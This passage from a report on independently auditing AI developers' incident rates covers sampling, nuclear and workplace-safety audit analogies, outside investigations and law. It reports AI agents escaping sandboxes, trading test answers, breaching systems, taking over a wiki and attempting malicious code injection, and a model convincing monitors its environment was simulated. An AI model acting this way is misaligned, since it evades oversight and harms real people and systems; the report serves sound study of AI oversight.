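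Auditors therefore use risk-based sampling, which means reading more of the records where they expect trouble. Suppose 2 million of the unflagged transcripts come from hacking tests or other work with internet access, and the auditor spends 270 of its 300 readings there. If it finds no incidents, at most about 22,000 of those 2 million contain one. The other 470 million get only 30 readings, which on their own can't rule out missed incidents in almost 10% of them. The overall limit is then much higher than before, unless the auditor assumes something about the transcripts it hardly read.

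| How the auditor uses 300 readings | Transcripts with incidents that could remain if it finds none |
|---|---|
| All at random | 4.7 million |
| 270 from the risky group and 30 from the rest | About 45 million |
| The same, assuming the rest fail at most a thousandth as often as the risky group | About 27,000 |

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption in the last row, and in 2026 Anthropic was sometimes wrong about where trouble would arise. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, came from a model doing routine tasks on web pages. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not cover risks from the platforms its outside contractors used to rate and converse with its models. An auditor who used that report to decide what to sample would have skipped those platforms, where a setting had switched off both the filters against biological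 weapons and the logging of flagged traffic for 11 months.

An auditor can reduce this danger by defining the risky group from facts in the system logs, such as internet access, permissions and disabled safeguards, rather than from the developer's assessment. The auditor should also reserve some readings for work that everyone considers safe. These may show that incidents are common there, but can't establish that they are rare.

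### A strong audit and a weak one

Each quarter, American nuclear power plants report their own safety performance indicators to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which checks them. One indicator is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns over the past year for every 7,000 hours the reactor ran. If that rate rises above three, the plant leaves the best of four colour-coded bands and can expect extra inspections.

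Omitting a single shutdown can bring a plant's rate below the threshold, since four shutdowns in 8,000 hours give a rate of 3.5 per 7,000 hours and three give 2.6. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants check each indicator about once a year against operators' logs, event reports and maintenance records. Plants keep most of these records to run the reactor, so it would be hard to falsify the indicator without falsifying working documents too. Federal rules also require the information that plants give the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects.

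The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects equipment and procedures directly, as well as using plants' indicators, because an audit can confirm that a figure is accurate but can't reveal a danger that the figure doesn't measure. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor vessel's steel lid. The plant's indicators had given no warning because none of them measured corrosion there.

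AI developers could adopt the resident inspectors, the annual comparison with working records and the legal duty of accuracy. Checking that their incident counts are complete would still be harder than at a nuclear plant. Nobody could plausibly overlook a reactor shutdown, because the reactor's electricity disappears from the grid, but an AI agent can leave its sandbox without anyone noticing.

Audits of American employers' injury logs were much weaker. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration each year audited about 250 of the roughly 130,000 workplaces in its survey of high-hazard industries. Inspectors often arrived around two years after the injuries and didn't routinely interview workers, many of whom had left by then. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners surveyed said they had come under pressure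 to undertreat injured workers, which can keep an injury off the log.

OSHA's audits were good at finding mistakes in what employers had written down, but they were likely to miss injuries that nobody had recorded. In the construction study described earlier, researchers found such injuries by comparing the logs with medical records. An AI auditor who arrived two years late would face the same problem, since the developer might have retired the model, deleted the transcripts and lost the engineers who remembered the case.

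### What AI developers have let outsiders see

No outsider appears to have audited an AI developer's incident rate in all these ways. Outsiders have mostly investigated particular incidents or reviewed a developer's arguments about risk.

In July 2026, METR described what outsiders would need to fully investigate a misbehaving model. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. They should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though narrower ones could provide basic facts sooner.

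The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was of the narrower kind. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's account of the episode covered two months. The investigation excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later compromise of OpenAI's systems and OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased model mainly involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

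Even so, the outsiders added a great deal. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes METR's 91-page report as the most comprehensive account of the incident, while OpenAI's 38-page report covered a longer period in less depth. But METR's report covers only one week, so it can't show how often such incidents occur.

METR's method also depended on AI analysis that was hard to verify, a weakness that any large audit will share. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), reading the records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the breach. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian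 Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning.

Even an honest AI reader can miscount incidents if it believes false claims in the records it reviews. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. If an auditor's AI reader made the same mistake, both counts would omit the incident and the audit would confirm the developer's figure. Auditors should have people read a random sample of what the AI reader cleared and, where they can, use an AI reader from a different developer.

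METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents and to employees, whom Anthropic permits to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, but the two can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR could, at least in principle, search the wider transcripts for incidents that Anthropic hasn't found.

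METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by late November 2026. Its list of updates includes no such report, but the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the findings are unpublished. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November report on how quickly Anthropic is improving its models is separate from the incident investigation.

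METR's report shows that an outsider can learn a lot from a developer's internal data without being able to share the evidence. METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

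In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had supplied non-public material for the review, but METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. This is modest evidence that reviewers can remain critical of a developer that gives them access.

### Evaluators inside the company

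In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies long term, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This arrangement is closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of resident inspectors than METR's short visits are.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

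METR has employee-level access at Anthropic, but Anthropic can still remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built. METR can describe the kind of information removed and say whether it agrees with the decision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. Evaluators on the middle of its three tiers can publish without permission, but those on the lowest see less, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

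OpenAI's pilot had stricter terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future.

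It is important that auditors of an incident rate be free to describe what the developer redacted. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer left three severe incidents out of its register. If the developer can delete that finding and forbid any mention of the deletion, readers will assume the audit found no problems. But readers will know to distrust the count if the auditor can say that the developer removed a finding about the register's completeness.

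### Discoveries without access

Outsiders have also discovered incidents without a developer's help. The best example is the discovery that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in 2026. SiliconANGLE reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. The agents had posted under more than 3,700 names, traded answers to timed web-search tasks and shared ways to escape their sandboxes.

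The researchers also used the edit history to date events. The agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May. Visitors from OpenAI's network, who browsed as a person would, appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode on 5 September, 76 days after those visits, and said it had treated the behaviour as a research matter.

As in an audit, the researchers traced records forward to OpenAI's public list of incidents and found an omission. They couldn't calculate a rate because they couldn't tell whether OpenAI's internal register had the same gap, or how many agents had done similar tasks without touching the wiki.

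Incidents can also be difficult to attribute, and one that nobody can attribute won't enter any developer's count. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which many companies use, so the addresses alone didn't identify OpenAI. In September, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the attempts resembled activity that Transluce had linked to OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute them.

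Outside testers are better able to check a developer's figures because they know which model they ran and keep their own transcripts. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July test in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued after learning that its targets were real people with no connection to the test.

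Outsiders can provide the second search in a capture-recapture estimate by finding incidents without relying on the developer's detectors. If outsiders find eight incidents and the developer had already recorded five of them, the developer probably records roughly 60% of incidents of that kind. But outsiders will mostly find incidents that leave public traces, such as wiki posts, and miss those confined to a company's own network.

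### What the law lets outsiders demand

Most of this access is voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026 commits Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies to independent evaluation, but has no legal force. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent interests beyond those of shareholders, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reported that it hadn't asked for one as of mid-August.

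Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large developers. These audits will help establish a baseline only if they check both the incident count and the amount of activity it is measured against. A company could fully comply with its published safety framework and still miscount its incidents, so an audit of compliance alone wouldn't show whether its incident rate was correct.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern the outsiders who would do the checking. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules meant to protect their independence. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. This protection would encourage developers to invite scrutiny, but being able to choose among several certifiers would give them a reason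 to pick the most lenient.

The EU has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations and request access to a model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. They are meant for investigating compliance and serious risks, and don't create a routine annual check of incident figures.

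GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 from a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. But EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation of such an incident, or require developers to share the lessons routinely. The brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

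1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot legal protection for those who report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

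The first two would bring compulsory reports much closer to a developer's full register. Better attribution would help with cases like the one in Canada, and preserved data would let an auditor search an old period again. None of the seven would require developers to report their exposure, though a requirement to record every run would fit naturally in a rule on preserving data.

The third recommendation is also not enough to establish an incident rate, because an investigation starts only after somebody has found and reported an incident. A developer that looks less hard for incidents will therefore face fewer investigations. Random audits avoid this problem because a developer that has recorded no incidents is as likely to be chosen as one that has recorded many. A law could require both, using investigations to explain failures and audits to check how many the developer has missed.

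### Independence, confidentiality and cost

AI developers often choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but a harsh report could lose it business with Anthropic worth far more than the audit fee.

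METR is partly independent of the AI companies it assesses. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage. It also depends on those companies to invite it back. An inspector can be funded by the companies it inspects without depending on their goodwill. Nuclear plants pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their inspectors, negotiate the scope of an inspection or refuse one. An AI auditor funded by a similar levy would have the same protection.

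Developers have good reasons to protect confidential information, though they can also use confidentiality as an excuse. Embedded staff could carry trade secrets to competitors, and transcripts may contain the private data of customers or victims. Attackers can also target auditors. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both cases as near misses and invested more in security.

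Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions in METR's November report make its work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the company's progress would help others go faster and so increase the risks. His argument is reasonable for training methods, but it applies much less to an incident rate, from which a competitor would learn almost nothing about building a model.

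The exposure figure, the number of runs, is more sensitive because it reveals how much a company uses its agents. A developer that doesn't want to publish it can set the baseline rate to 100, report the later rate as a percentage of the baseline, and give the number of incidents in each period. If incidents fall from 40 to 30 while runs double, the reported rate falls from 100 to 37.5. Readers could work out that runs had doubled, but not how many there were. An auditor would check the real totals privately.

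Outside evaluators may be shorter of researchers than of money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers. METR estimates that the AI usage alone in its six-day investigation at OpenAI was worth about $400,000 at public prices, and OpenAI bore the cost.

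Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team, which he compares with the much larger ones that examine big banks, to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. He is right if an audit has to cover everything a developer does.

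Checking one published rate is a smaller job. An auditor might trace ten entries in the incident register, read 490 flagged runs that staff left out of it and sample 300 unflagged ones. At half an hour each, those 800 transcripts would take one person ten weeks, plus the time to plant test cases and recompute the denominator. Long runs would take more time to read, and if a developer had millions of flags, the auditor would have to sample them instead of reading them all. Six people could still do this for one company every year. They could find out whether staff record what the detectors catch and whether the denominator is right, but they couldn't rule out a few break-ins among hundreds of millions of unflagged transcripts.
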